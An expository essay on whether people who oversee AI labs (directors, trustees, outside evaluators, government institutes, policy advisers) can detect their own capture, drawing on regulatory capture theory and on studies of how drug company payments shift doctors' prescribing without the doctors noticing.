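# Can the people who oversee AI labs detect their own capture?

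## What capture is and who oversees AI labs

Capture is the process by which the people who supervise an industry come to judge it much as its own members would. Economists and political scientists developed the idea to explain why some government regulators side with the companies they regulate. Researchers have since applied it to auditors, company boards and expert advisers, and in the past few years to the people who oversee AI labs. AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are the companies that develop the most capable AI models.

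An overseer is anyone whose role is to judge or constrain an AI lab on behalf of others. Many overseers have ties to the labs they judge. A tie is any link that could give an overseer a reason to favour a lab, such as money, shares, free computing, access, job prospects, friendship or a shared identity. A tie does not prove capture, and people with ties can judge well. But capture does not require dishonesty, so a captured overseer may sincerely deny it.

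### The overseers

Directors appoint and dismiss a lab's chief executive, approve its largest commitments and are responsible for its stated mission. Some labs have another oversight body in addition to the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can choose some of the company's directors, and its members hold no shares in the company. Directors and trustees depend on the lab's managers for most of their information about it, and on one another's goodwill to get anything done.

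Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models and check what labs say about safety. They decide which tests to run, which results are worrying and how to word the findings, but they depend on the labs for access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that outside evaluations typically happen when a lab invites or pays for them, and that the lab controls the terms in both cases. Evaluators still depend on the labs under the "embedding" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, which gives some of them access close to an employee's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that labs can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, usually through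 contracts the public never sees. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so this is partly the evaluators' own description of their position.

Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models and advise other parts of government. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a deliberate division of labour in which other agencies regulate, leaving the institutes freer to work closely with companies, but warns that this closeness could lead to capture. The US institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The division of labour may not last, since a US draft bill of June 2026 would have CAISI license private evaluators. The institutes depend on labs for early access to models and on governments for their budgets and powers.

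Policy advisers work in think tanks, universities and legislators' offices. They seldom make decisions themselves, but they shape the options officials consider. Lawmakers who know they lack expertise look for it elsewhere, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that they often get it from large technology companies with an interest in what lawmakers decide. Advisers depend on those companies for information and sometimes for funding. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024. Industry's influence on academics came up in 10 of them as a way to influence policy. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, because officials need the technical knowledge.

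### Conflict of interest and independence

A conflict of interest exists when a tie creates a risk of biased judgment, whether or not bias results. Sah (2023) stresses in *How Should the US Federal Government Oversee Clinicians’ Relationships With Industry?* that a doctor with a conflict of interest may still give unbiased advice, but that the conflict can damage public trust even if the advice is sound.

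Those two harms correspond to a distinction that auditors make. Independence of mind means judging as one would have without the tie. Independence in appearance means having no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt one's judgment. An outsider can check appearance by reading contracts and lists of shareholdings, but nobody can inspect a mind that way. A person can also have one kind of independence without the other. An evaluator who owns a lab's shares might still judge it fairly, and a trustee who owns none might have absorbed its outlook from friends on the staff.

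Professionals tend to vouch for their own objectivity. In July 2000 executives of leading accounting firms, including Arthur Andersen, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that professionalism kept their people objective despite conflicts of interest. A year later the scandal at the energy company Enron implicated Andersen, which then surrendered its accounting licences. Sah uses the episode as an illustration, and it can't serve as more than that, because the executives may have believed what they said or may only have been defending their business.

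### From regulation for sale to sincere belief

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. The rival view was that governments regulate to protect the public. Stigler treated the state's power to coerce as a resource that a politically strong industry would use to keep out new competitors, fix prices or hamper substitutes.

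One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railways mainly on short journeys, so Stigler expected tighter limits in states where the average rail haul was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The limits for four-wheel trucks followed all three patterns across 48 states. Texas and Louisiana targeted the railways' competitors more directly, by letting trucks that served two or more railway stations carry only half the load of trucks that served one.

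Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although later writers attached the idea to it. In Stigler's account, politicians and industries traded favours, and they could be fully aware of their own motives.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) examined why US bank regulators generally adopted the positions that banks favoured in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009. Staff moved freely between the agencies and the banks, which fits Stigler's account. But many officials also seem to have believed, with support from eminent economists, that lightly regulated markets served the public. To explain why officials accepted this contested belief so readily, Kwak proposed that regulators absorb an industry's assumptions through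 identity, status and relationships, a process he called cultural capture.

Identity matters because people trust members of their own group more. In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss military trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the platoons had been assigned at random. In an experiment on status, researchers gave some players a "star", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money. Relationships affect behavior partly because people are watched by others they will meet again. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on how fast the colleagues sitting behind them worked, but not when they seldom shared a shift. Company boards may show a similar effect. Kwak cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort, who argued that collegiality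 can improve a board's work but that social ties bias how its members weigh claims against one another.

Kwak also describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. The person actually worked for the bank's main regulator, which kept a team on the premises.

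The experiments, which involve small sums and checkout speeds, make the three routes plausible for regulators but don't show that any banking rule came about this way. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. He expects it to matter most where regulators resemble people in the industry and know many of them, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are technical.

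The economist Willem Buiter described central bankers who take on the banks' view of reality "as if by osmosis", and called this cognitive regulatory capture. Cognitive capture, as it is called for short, works through beliefs and framing, so the overseer sincerely holds a view that favours those being overseen.

### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the volume in which Kwak's chapter appeared, think that most allegations of capture outrun their evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore do three things:

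1. Give an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted with the intent of causing that move, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive may justify an investigation, but it does not meet this standard, and neither does the fact that the industry gained. Stigler had recommended the opposite approach, deducing a law's purpose from its effects. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the pattern in the truck limits shows who gained but not what the railways did to bring it about. Their best American candidate for capture is the old Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market for decades, and even there they consider proof of intent and action elusive. They apply the same test to cultural capture, while granting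 that the officials may not be fully aware of it. They accept that the test will miss some real cases.

In AI policy, the first difficulty is defining the public interest. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for regulating AI, and only the prevention of harm came up in nearly every interview. When they were interviewed in early 2024, most of them did not think that industry had captured US AI policy. By contrast, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the large AI companies' control of narrative and regulation as a significant threat to the rule of law. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, evidence that companies tried to influence policy would support a charge of capture only if whoever made the charge also stated what the public interest was and showed that policy had moved away from it.

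Carpenter and Moss were writing about policies and agencies. Their requirement of intent fits a single overseer badly, because a friendship can bias someone's judgment without anyone at the lab planning it, and the resulting report is just as misleading. Capture of a person is better defined as a lasting shift of an overseer's judgment toward the interests of the overseen, caused by ties rather than evidence. An accuser still has to show what the overseer should have concluded, that the overseer's judgment moved away from it, and that the tie was the cause. The first of these may be easier to establish for a person than for a policy. Carpenter suggested in the online publication ProMarket that the public interest could be read from the statutes an agency exists to carry out. An evaluator's terms of engagement or the lab's own published safety policy could serve the same purpose.

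Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when regulation still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. For example, an evaluator who softens one finding in twenty may still do more good than harm.

### An evaluator softens a finding

Suppose an evaluator works inside a lab for a year, testing whether its models refuse to help with cyberattacks. In her first month, a model's safeguards fail in 12 of 200 attempts, and she writes that they are inadequate for release. A year later, a new model's safeguards also fail in 12 of 200 attempts, but she writes that they are robust, with some residual failures.

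She might have taken a bribe, agreeing to write a mild report in return for a manager's promise of a job. In that case she knows what she did, and a message or a witness could expose it. Kwak points out that someone acting from plain self-interest would also change the verdict again for a better offer from the other side. Beliefs that people hold because of their friends or their self-image are harder to change.

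Or she might have softened the finding because, during the year, the lab gave her logs showing that a second filter had blocked 11 of the 12 harmful answers before a user could have seen them. A stranger with the same logs would have softened it too. This is honest persuasion by good evidence, even though the lab benefits and even if the person who gave her the logs had become a friend.

She might have agreed with the lab all along that delaying new models does more harm than releasing them. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalls that distinguishing cultural capture from ideology was the hard part of his work. Timing helps, because an old conviction ought to appear in her earlier reports and in her reports on other labs. Her harsh first report counts against that explanation. Labs can still tilt oversight without changing anyone's mind by picking evaluators who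 already agree with them. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

In cognitive capture, the overseer's colleagues mention the second filter over lunch. She likes and trusts them, so she does not ask for the logs, which she would have demanded from a lab she did not know. She uses their word "residual" in the new report, which she considers more accurate than the old one.

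Most real cases will mix evidence with social influence. Kwak expects social influences to make people more willing to adopt beliefs that already have a plausible justification. The second filter may well exist and work, so the overseer's conclusion could be correct even though she had not checked it. Being persuaded by the logs would feel much the same to her as being persuaded by the lunch, because in both cases she understands the system better than she did a year ago.

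### What self-detection requires

To detect her own capture, the evaluator has to compare the judgment she made (J₁) with the one she would have made on the same evidence without the tie (J₀). The effect of the tie is the difference, J₁ − J₀. She knows J₁, but nobody observes J₀, because she had the friendships that year. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it applies to any effect on a single case.

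The available substitutes are all imperfect. Her report from the first month is not J₀, because she has since learned things that ought to change her mind. A colleague with no ties to the lab is a different person with different standards. She can try to imagine how she would have judged as a stranger, but she would be using the judgment that is in question. Researchers can avoid this problem for groups by assigning ties at random and comparing averages, as the platoon experiment did. This shows the average effect but not the effect on each individual, and Kwak doubts that anyone could run such experiments on real regulatory decisions.

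People sometimes notice a change in themselves. Within days of attending a briefing at the US Treasury in 2009, the finance blogger Steve Randy Waldman noticed that he had more sympathy for the officials than before, and he wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little". He could not have known from this how far his later judgments would shift, or how much of the shift the officials' arguments would justify. Contact spread over a year of lunches also lacks the clear before and after of a single meeting.

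### The argument in five steps

The case for distrusting overseers' accounts of their own independence runs as follows:

1. Ties shift professional judgment.
2. The people affected usually do not notice.
3. The cause is general and not peculiar to medicine.
4. AI overseers have ties of the relevant kind.
5. So their own reports of independence are weak evidence, and AI oversight needs outside checks.

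The evidence comes from medicine because the best measurements are of doctors, whose prescriptions and payments from drug companies are both recorded. Sah reports that doctors who take such payments prescribe their sponsors' drugs more often than other doctors do. That pattern alone does not establish the first step, since companies may prefer to pay doctors who already like their products. The third of the five steps is the most open to doubt. A doctor chooses between similar drugs many times a week, whereas an evaluator may write a handful of reports a year and have colleagues read the drafts, so a cause that affects doctors might have a weaker or stronger effect on evaluators.

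The conclusion would hold even if most overseers were independent, because it concerns how useful their statements are as evidence. A sincere statement of independence is informative only if independent people make it more often than captured people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a group of overseers are captured, and that 95% of the independent ones and 90% of the captured ones call themselves independent. About 29% of those who call themselves independent are then captured, so the statement lowers the estimate by only about one percentage point. If only 20% of the captured overseers called themselves independent, the figure would fall to about 8%, and asking overseers about themselves would be a useful test. The usefulness of a self-report therefore depends largely on the second step of the argument. The call for outside checks needs separate support, because the people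 who carry them out may also have ties, and a check is useful only if it detects shifts that the overseer's own account leaves out.

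## How drug company payments change what doctors prescribe

The first step of the argument is that ties shift professional judgment. Researchers can test this on American doctors using two sets of federal records. One lists what drug companies give each doctor, and the other lists what each doctor prescribes to patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. Researchers can join the two to check whether doctors who had lunch with a sales representative went on to prescribe more of the representative's drug. But companies choose which doctors to take to lunch, so those doctors might have prescribed more of the drug anyway.

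### The Open Payments register

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. Since August 2013, the law has required drug and medical device makers to track what they give doctors and report it to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. For 2025, according to CMS's *Data Overview*, companies reported $14.67 billion, including $9.50 billion for research and $3.92 billion in "general" payments, such as meals, travel, speaking fees and consulting fees. That year's records include 667,898 physicians. Studies of prescribing mostly use the data on general payments.

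For 2026, a company may leave a payment of less than $13.82 out of the register unless the doctor's total for the year passes $138.13, according to CMS's *Data Collection*. Free drug samples do not appear in it at all.

An Open Payments entry gives the doctor's name and address, the amount and usually the drug involved. The prescription data come mostly from Medicare Part D, which covers drugs that patients collect from a pharmacy, and each claim includes the prescriber's identification number. Open Payments did not include that number until 2021, so earlier researchers had to match doctors by name and address. Huang, Li and Basu, in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship*, accepted a match if the name was unique within a state and checked the rest by hand. As is usual, they counted doctors missing from the register as unpaid. A failed match therefore puts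 a paid doctor in the unpaid group, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Payments are common and mostly small. *Physician Payments from Industry Are Associated with Greater Medicare Part D Prescribing* (Perlis and Perlis, 2016) linked payment and prescribing data for 2013 and found that 47% of 725,169 Medicare prescribers received payments. The median recipient got $138.

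### One meal

*Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) looked at four heavily prescribed branded drugs that each had close alternatives. The data covered 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments connected with the drugs. Meals made up 95% of the payments, and their average value was under $20.

Doctors who received a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more often, relative to its alternatives, than doctors who received none. The odds were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin (a cholesterol drug), 1.52 for olmesartan (a blood pressure drug), 1.70 for nebivolol (a beta blocker) and 2.18 for desvenlafaxine (an antidepressant). Doctors who received more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the promoted drug at even higher rates.

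An odds ratio can make a small change in prescribing look large. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). Rosuvastatin made up 8.8% of statin prescriptions, and multiplying the odds by 1.18 would raise that share to about 10.2%. Desvenlafaxine made up only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, so an odds ratio of 2.18 would raise its share to about 1.3%, which is less than one extra prescription in a hundred.

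DeJong and colleagues say they found an association, not a cause. Their payment data cover August to December 2013, but their prescription data cover the whole year, so doctors wrote many of the prescriptions before the meal.

### Dose and timing

Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?*, reviewed every study of the question they could find up to September 2020. Of the 36 studies, 30 found a positive association in every analysis, and the other six had both positive and null findings. Of the 101 separate analyses in these studies, 89 were positive.

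All 36 studies could share the same flaw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mitchell and colleagues rated 21 of them at serious risk of bias and warned that researchers may have left null results unpublished. They still thought a causal link likely, for two reasons. In 25 studies, doctors who received more money or more meals also prescribed more, a pattern known as dose-response. In all nine studies that examined timing, the payments and the prescribing occurred in the order that a causal effect would require.

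A dose-response pattern, in which doctors who are paid more prescribe more of the company's drug, is weak evidence that payments change prescribing. The company, not an experimenter, decides how much each doctor receives, and it would produce the same pattern by rewarding doctors who already prescribed the most. A rise in prescribing after a payment is stronger evidence, provided the researcher knows what the doctor was prescribing in the months before.

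Later work has also found null results. The American College of Cardiology's *Patients With Physicians Receiving Industry Payments More Likely to Be Prescribed PCSK9is* (2026) summarises a study that used data on individual patients, which let the researchers adjust for who needed the drug. Patients of paid doctors had higher odds of getting the promoted drug for cholesterol (odds ratio 1.35) and for heart failure (1.43). For atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, the ratio was 0.99, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect. Doctors who received larger payments still prescribed more of the atrial fibrillation drug. Both atrial fibrillation findings could occur if a company gave its largest fees to doctors who already favoured its drug.

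### Comparing doctors with themselves

Sales departments monitor what doctors prescribe and send their representatives to the high prescribers. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2020) found that doctors who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9% more of it by value than doctors who never received one.

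They got round the problem by measuring how each doctor's prescribing changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dr A prescribes 20 packs of a drug a month, has lunch with the company and then prescribes 21. Dr B never meets the company and prescribes 10 packs a month throughout. A researcher with data only from after the lunch would find that Dr A prescribes more than twice as much as Dr B, but would need the earlier data to see that Dr A's prescribing rose by only one pack, or 5%.

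Carey, Lieber and Miller did this for 492,767 doctors and 574 drugs, using the records of a fifth of Part D patients from 2013 to 2015. Leaving out some controls for payments by rival companies, their model is

y(p, d, t) = α(p, d) + γ(d, t) + β(r) + ε

Here y is the amount of drug d that doctor p prescribes in month t. α is a physician-drug fixed effect, a separate constant for each pairing of a doctor with a drug. It accounts for the doctor's usual preference for that drug and anything else that stays the same over time, such as the doctor's specialty and town. γ accounts for anything that affected the drug everywhere in that month, such as a television campaign. β(r) is the extra prescribing r months after a doctor's first recorded payment, compared with the month just before that payment, and ε is random error.

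Economists call this an event study, and it is useful partly because it covers the months before the payment, when r is negative. If companies were paying doctors whose prescribing was already rising, β would rise before the payment. Carey, Lieber and Miller found no such rise over the preceding twelve months. Prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors began to diverge only in the month of the payment.

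Over the first six months, monthly spending on the promoted drug rose by about $12 per doctor, or 5.2%, and the number of patients taking it rose by 2.2%. Over the first year, the rise in spending averaged 7.6%. Spending rose faster than patient numbers because the effect came mainly from expensive drugs. These figures are from a March 2021 revision of the paper and include the effect of any further payments during the year, usually one or two. In the first version, Carey, Lieber and Miller estimated the effect of a single payment at 4% over a year.

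Restricting the analysis to payments of $20 or less hardly changed the result. A rise of this size is also well worth the expense to a drug company. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate, in a rough calculation they call speculative, that a company spends about $596 on a year of visits to a doctor and gains about $3,051 in sales.

Carey, Daly and Li (2024), in *Nothing for Something*, used nearly the same method on cancer drugs that doctors administer themselves, which Medicare covers through a different part of the programme. Among more than 20,000 doctors who treated cancer, 67% received at least one payment for a cancer drug between 2014 and 2018, and 97% of these payments were meals. Spending on the promoted drug rose by 4.1%, starting in the month of the payment, and stayed up for about ten months. Again, trends did not differ before the payment.

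Flat earlier trends do not prove that the payments caused the increase in prescribing. A cardiologist who opens a heart failure clinic in March will prescribe more heart failure drugs from then on, and the clinic may attract a sales representative who buys her lunch that same month. The estimated effect of the lunch would then include her extra prescriptions. But coincidences like this are unlikely to have produced a sharp jump across so many doctors and drugs in two separate parts of Medicare, and a causal effect of a few per cent is a much more likely explanation.

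### Why the odds looked so much larger

DeJong and colleagues' ratios of 1.18 to 2.18 differ from the later estimates of 4% or 5% partly because they measure different things. The ratios compare a drug's share of its class across different doctors, while the later event studies measured the change in how much the same doctors prescribed. Targeting accounts for much of the remaining gap. Mitchell, Dusetzina and colleagues (2023) analysed the same patients both ways in *Pharmaceutical industry payments and delivery of non-recommended and low value cancer drugs*, which makes it possible to see how much. They chose four situations in which a cancer drug was inadvisable or poor value, and measured how much more often patients received it if their oncologist had taken money from the manufacturer in the past year.

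| Drug and situation | Paid against unpaid doctors, adjusted for patients (percentage points) | Same doctor, when paid and when not (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Denosumab, in a type of prostate cancer for which guidelines advise against it | +17.5 | +7.4 |
| Growth factors, for patients at low risk of the fever they prevent | +5.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Nab-paclitaxel, in place of the cheaper paclitaxel | +7.6 | +1.7 |
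| Branded drugs with a generic or near-identical version | −4.6 | +1.2 (not significant) |

For growth factors, almost all of the difference disappears, which suggests that companies were paying doctors who already used them freely. For denosumab, the difference shrinks by more than half, but 7.4 points remain, and those doctors received a median of $63 in a year.

Comparing doctors with themselves may also remove some of the influence being measured. A fixed effect absorbs everything about a doctor that stays constant during the study, including any influence from years of friendly contact beforehand. The comparison also treats months without payment as free of influence, although some may carry over. Both Carey papers excluded doctors who were already receiving payments when the data began, because they needed a year without payments for comparison, and Carey, Daly and Li accept that their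 results apply best to doctors who meet companies occasionally. These estimates therefore measure the effect of a new tie well but are a poor measure of the effect of a long one, which is closer to capture in the sense of a lasting shift of judgment.

The effect of payments also varies by drug. *No Free Lunch?*, by Grennan, Myers and colleagues, uses the conflict-of-interest policies of academic medical centres to estimate the causal effect. These policies also changed the payments that other doctors received, for reasons plausibly unrelated to those doctors' own prescribing. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite an early version of this work, which found that a meal raised cardiologists' prescribing of the promoted statin by about 70%. They also cite estimates of about 14% for an antipsychotic and 10% for small payments connected with blood thinners. Grennan and colleagues found that companies target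 the doctors who respond most, so estimates based on those doctors will overstate the effect on others.

At the other extreme, the effect on the total cost of a patient's care may be tiny. *Industry Payments to Cardiologists Are Associated With Higher Medicare Spending* (2026) covers 26,805 cardiologists, who received an average of $3,958 in payments. Each additional $10,000 in payments was associated with only $14.10 more spending per patient.

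### What happened to the patients

A change in prescribing may harm patients, help them or make no difference. Carey, Lieber and Miller looked for harm in two places and found none.

One was the switch to generics. When a patent expires, cheaper copies appear, and a doctor who keeps patients on the original serves the company at the patients' expense. Five major drugs lost their patents during the study. Paid doctors moved their patients to the generic at least as fast as unpaid doctors did, and slightly faster for four of the five drugs, although the differences were within the margin of error. This test is weaker than it seems, because companies had mostly stopped paying doctors for these drugs by the time the generics arrived, and state laws let pharmacists make the substitution themselves. More recently, *Industry Payments and Prescribing of Brand-Name Multiple Sclerosis Medications in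 Medicare* (2026) linked payments to fewer generic prescriptions, so the null result may not hold for every disease.

Carey, Lieber and Miller also looked at the quality of the drugs prescribed. For statins, one group of blood pressure drugs and the newer antipsychotics, they scored each drug by how well it worked in trials, then tracked the average score of each doctor's prescriptions. It barely moved after a payment, and they could rule out an average fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. The 2020 version of the paper had reported a fall, but one too small to matter to patients. The score treats a drug as equally good for everybody, so it would not fall if a doctor gave an excellent drug to people who did not need it.

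Carey, Daly and Li found that after a first payment from a drug company, doctors gave cancer drugs to 6.3% more patients, and the patients they treated had a lower expected risk of dying than before. Spending on cancer drugs rose by 8.9%. The share of patients who died within a year did not change, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.74 percentage points. The researchers calculate that this share should have fallen by about two percentage points if the newer drugs had worked as well in these patients as in clinical trials. In a 2024 report by the radio station KALW, PhRMA, the drug companies' trade association, responded by pointing to its code of conduct for sales representatives.

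### Are the visits educational?

Companies and many doctors defend the visits as a way of keeping up with research. The American Medical Association's position is that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025*. The defence deserves attention because a $16 entry for a meal in the register usually marks a visit during which a representative also talked about a drug. Researchers measure the effect of the whole visit and cannot separate the effect of the meal from that of the conversation. If sound evidence in the conversation changed the doctor's mind, the doctor was honestly persuaded, as was the evaluator who read the logs.

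Some evidence supports the defence of these payments. In *No Free Lunch?*, Grennan and colleagues estimate that high prices lead doctors to prescribe too little of certain heart drugs, and that payments bring prescribing closer to the best level. Carey, Lieber and Miller cite earlier research in which marketing mainly informed doctors during a drug's first 6 to 14 months on the market and mainly persuaded them after that.

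But if visits generally taught doctors which drugs work best, their patients should have ended up on better drugs. They did not in the three drug classes that Carey, Lieber and Miller scored, and cancer patients did not live longer. Better information is also a poor explanation for the extra denosumab, because guidelines advised against it for the patients who received it.

Another difficulty is that the effect fades. A doctor who had learned that a drug was better would have reason to keep prescribing it, but in both Carey papers the increase disappeared within about a year. Studies of multiple sclerosis drugs show a similar pattern. According to the news report *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue*, doctors were 34% more likely to prescribe a company's drugs if it had paid them that same year, but only 3% more likely if the payment was four years earlier.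 This looks more like the result of being reminded of a drug than of learning about it, although doctors do forget what they learn, and newer evidence may replace it. It also means that a single lunch does not capture a doctor for long, so companies that want a lasting effect have to keep visiting.

Some doctors also argue that payments from rival companies cancel out. The first version of Carey, Lieber and Miller's paper partly supports this, reporting that a payment from a competitor offset some of the effect of the original one. Keetley, Zakaria and colleagues (2026), in *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?*, examined 2,460 oncologists who prescribed from classes containing three competing drugs. The proportion who had received payments for all three ranged from 1.6% to 34.3%, depending on the class, so most doctors could not have benefited from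 any balancing. Those with payments for all three still prescribed differently from unpaid doctors. In one class of breast cancer drugs, they chose the least popular drug for 3.3% of prescriptions, compared with 0.1% among unpaid doctors. The study compared different doctors, so companies' targeting of particular doctors could explain some of the difference.

### Differences between doctors

Huang and colleagues tried to find out which doctors respond to drug company payments. They had 267 primary care doctors and cardiologists divide real money between themselves and an anonymous stranger 25 times, at varying exchange rates. They classified the 48 who clearly put more weight on the stranger's gain as altruistic. Then they looked up all the doctors' payments and prescriptions.

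Huang and colleagues compared doctors who had received a payment for a drug with doctors who would receive one later. A year after the payment, less altruistic doctors were making about 2.5 more claims a year for the drug, and altruistic doctors about 2.8 fewer. If drug company visits only informed doctors, it is hard to see why generosity towards strangers would matter. The gap between altruistic and less altruistic doctors was widest for diabetes drugs and blood thinners, which have many close substitutes. For heart drugs with few substitutes, cardiologists prescribed more after a payment whether or not they were altruistic, and Huang and colleagues think the visits may have conveyed useful information in those cases.

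Forty-eight doctors is a small sample, and the result depends on the comparison group. When Huang and colleagues included doctors who never received a payment, they found that the altruistic doctors' prescribing had already been rising. After adjusting for that trend, they found no clear effect of the payment on this group. The less altruistic doctors prescribed more after a payment in both analyses. An average rise of 5% can therefore include large rises among some doctors and none among others, so a doctor cannot tell from the average how the lunches she accepted have affected her own prescribing.

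## What doctors believe about influence on themselves

The second step of the argument is that people usually do not notice when their judgment shifts. Most of the evidence comes from surveys in which doctors say whether drug companies influence them and whether the companies influence other doctors.

### Doctors on themselves and on their colleagues

*Of principles and pens* (Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee, 2001) reports a confidential survey answered by 105 of the 117 residents (doctors in specialist training) in a university's internal medicine programme. Of those who answered, 61% said that promotions and contact with the drug industry did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other physicians were similarly unaffected.

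Even if everyone in the 16% was also in the 61%, that leaves 45% of the residents who exempted themselves but not other physicians. Any one of them could be right, since a resident who skips the lunches may well be less influenced than most. But suppose the residents meant that most other physicians are influenced, that they were right, and that other physicians are much like them. Then more than half of the residents would be influenced. At most 39% said they were, so at least 11% would be wrong about themselves. If the companies influenced 80% of the residents, at least 41% would be wrong.

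The two beliefs are compatible if the residents meant only that some other physicians are influenced, or if they were thinking of older doctors who see more sales representatives. The residents may also have been right about themselves and too cynical about everyone else. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee did not examine prescriptions, so they could not tell which residents were mistaken. They did find that residents accepted gifts against their own principles. All 13 who considered free conference lunches inappropriate had accepted them, and all 18 who considered free pens inappropriate had accepted those.

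*Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* (Salmasi, Ming and Khan, 2016) reviews 15 studies from nine countries. It reports that all 15 show physicians almost always believing that sales visits can influence their colleagues but not themselves, but "all" is too strong, because the review also describes doctors who admit to being influenced. In one American study, 36% of trainee eye doctors said they had changed their prescribing because of what a representative told them, and 77% because free samples were available. At a hospital in Peru, about 88% of doctors said that gifts and sponsored lunches had no effect on them. Steinman, Harper and colleagues (2007), in *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin*, estimate that between one-third and two-thirds of doctors in such surveys think representatives influence them, and that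 more think so of other physicians. Doctors therefore see themselves as less influenced than their colleagues more consistently than they deny being influenced at all.

Some British family doctors in Salmasi and colleagues' review thought friendship with drug representatives protected them. One argued that a representative the doctor had known for years would not lie, because the doctor would find out within months. Others said they sometimes prescribed a representative's product because they had this kind of long relationship.

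The public is more likely than doctors to think that drug companies influence prescribing. Saito, Mukohara and colleagues (2023) compared the views of 1,636 Japanese physicians and 1,000 members of the public in *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians*. They found that 10.5% of the physicians thought restaurant meals from drug companies influenced prescribing, compared with 56.2% of the public. The figures were 14.1% and 53.5% for information from drug company representatives, and 2.1% and 14.8% for stationery.

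The public's answers don't measure influence either. The physicians replied by post and the public through an internet panel that closed after 1,000 responses, so neither group was a random sample. Public opinion also varies between surveys. *Knowledge, Beliefs and Attitudes of Patients and the General Public*, a review of such surveys, includes one from 2009 in which 41% of 903 people thought gifts influenced prescribing. But the physicians' low figure for meals is hard to reconcile with the rise in prescribing that follows even cheap meals.

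Only 13.1% of the Japanese physicians called the meals even somewhat appropriate, while 23.1% of the public found them acceptable. Most physicians must therefore have neither approved of the meals nor thought them influential. They may have worried about looking less independent while taking for granted that their judgment was unaffected.

### Beliefs set beside behaviour

To find out whether doctors are wrong about themselves, researchers need to compare what doctors say with what they do. Orlowski and Wateska tried this in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns* (1992). Drug companies had invited doctors from a large American hospital to two all-expenses-paid symposia at resorts, one promoting a new intravenous antibiotic and the other a new intravenous heart drug. Ten doctors attended each symposium, and each doctor could bring a partner (Brax,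 Fadlallah and colleagues, *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, 2017).

Orlowski and Wateska interviewed the doctors. Most of those who attended had believed that such a trip would not change their prescribing. The researchers also tracked the hospital's use of both drugs for 22 months before each symposium and 17 months after it. Average use of the antibiotic rose from 81 units to 272, and use of the heart drug rose from 34 to 87. Use at other large hospitals followed a significantly different pattern over the same period.

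Orlowski and Wateska used the pharmacy's stock records, which give totals for the hospital rather than for each doctor. The increase could have come from colleagues who didn't go on the trip, or from the minority who did expect it to affect them. The Cato Institute's *Uncertain Diagnosis* also objects to research of this kind because doctors who attend sales events may already want to change what they prescribe. The doctors on the trip had also listened to presentations about the drug, and a doctor who found those convincing could prescribe more of it while sincerely believing that the resort had no influence.

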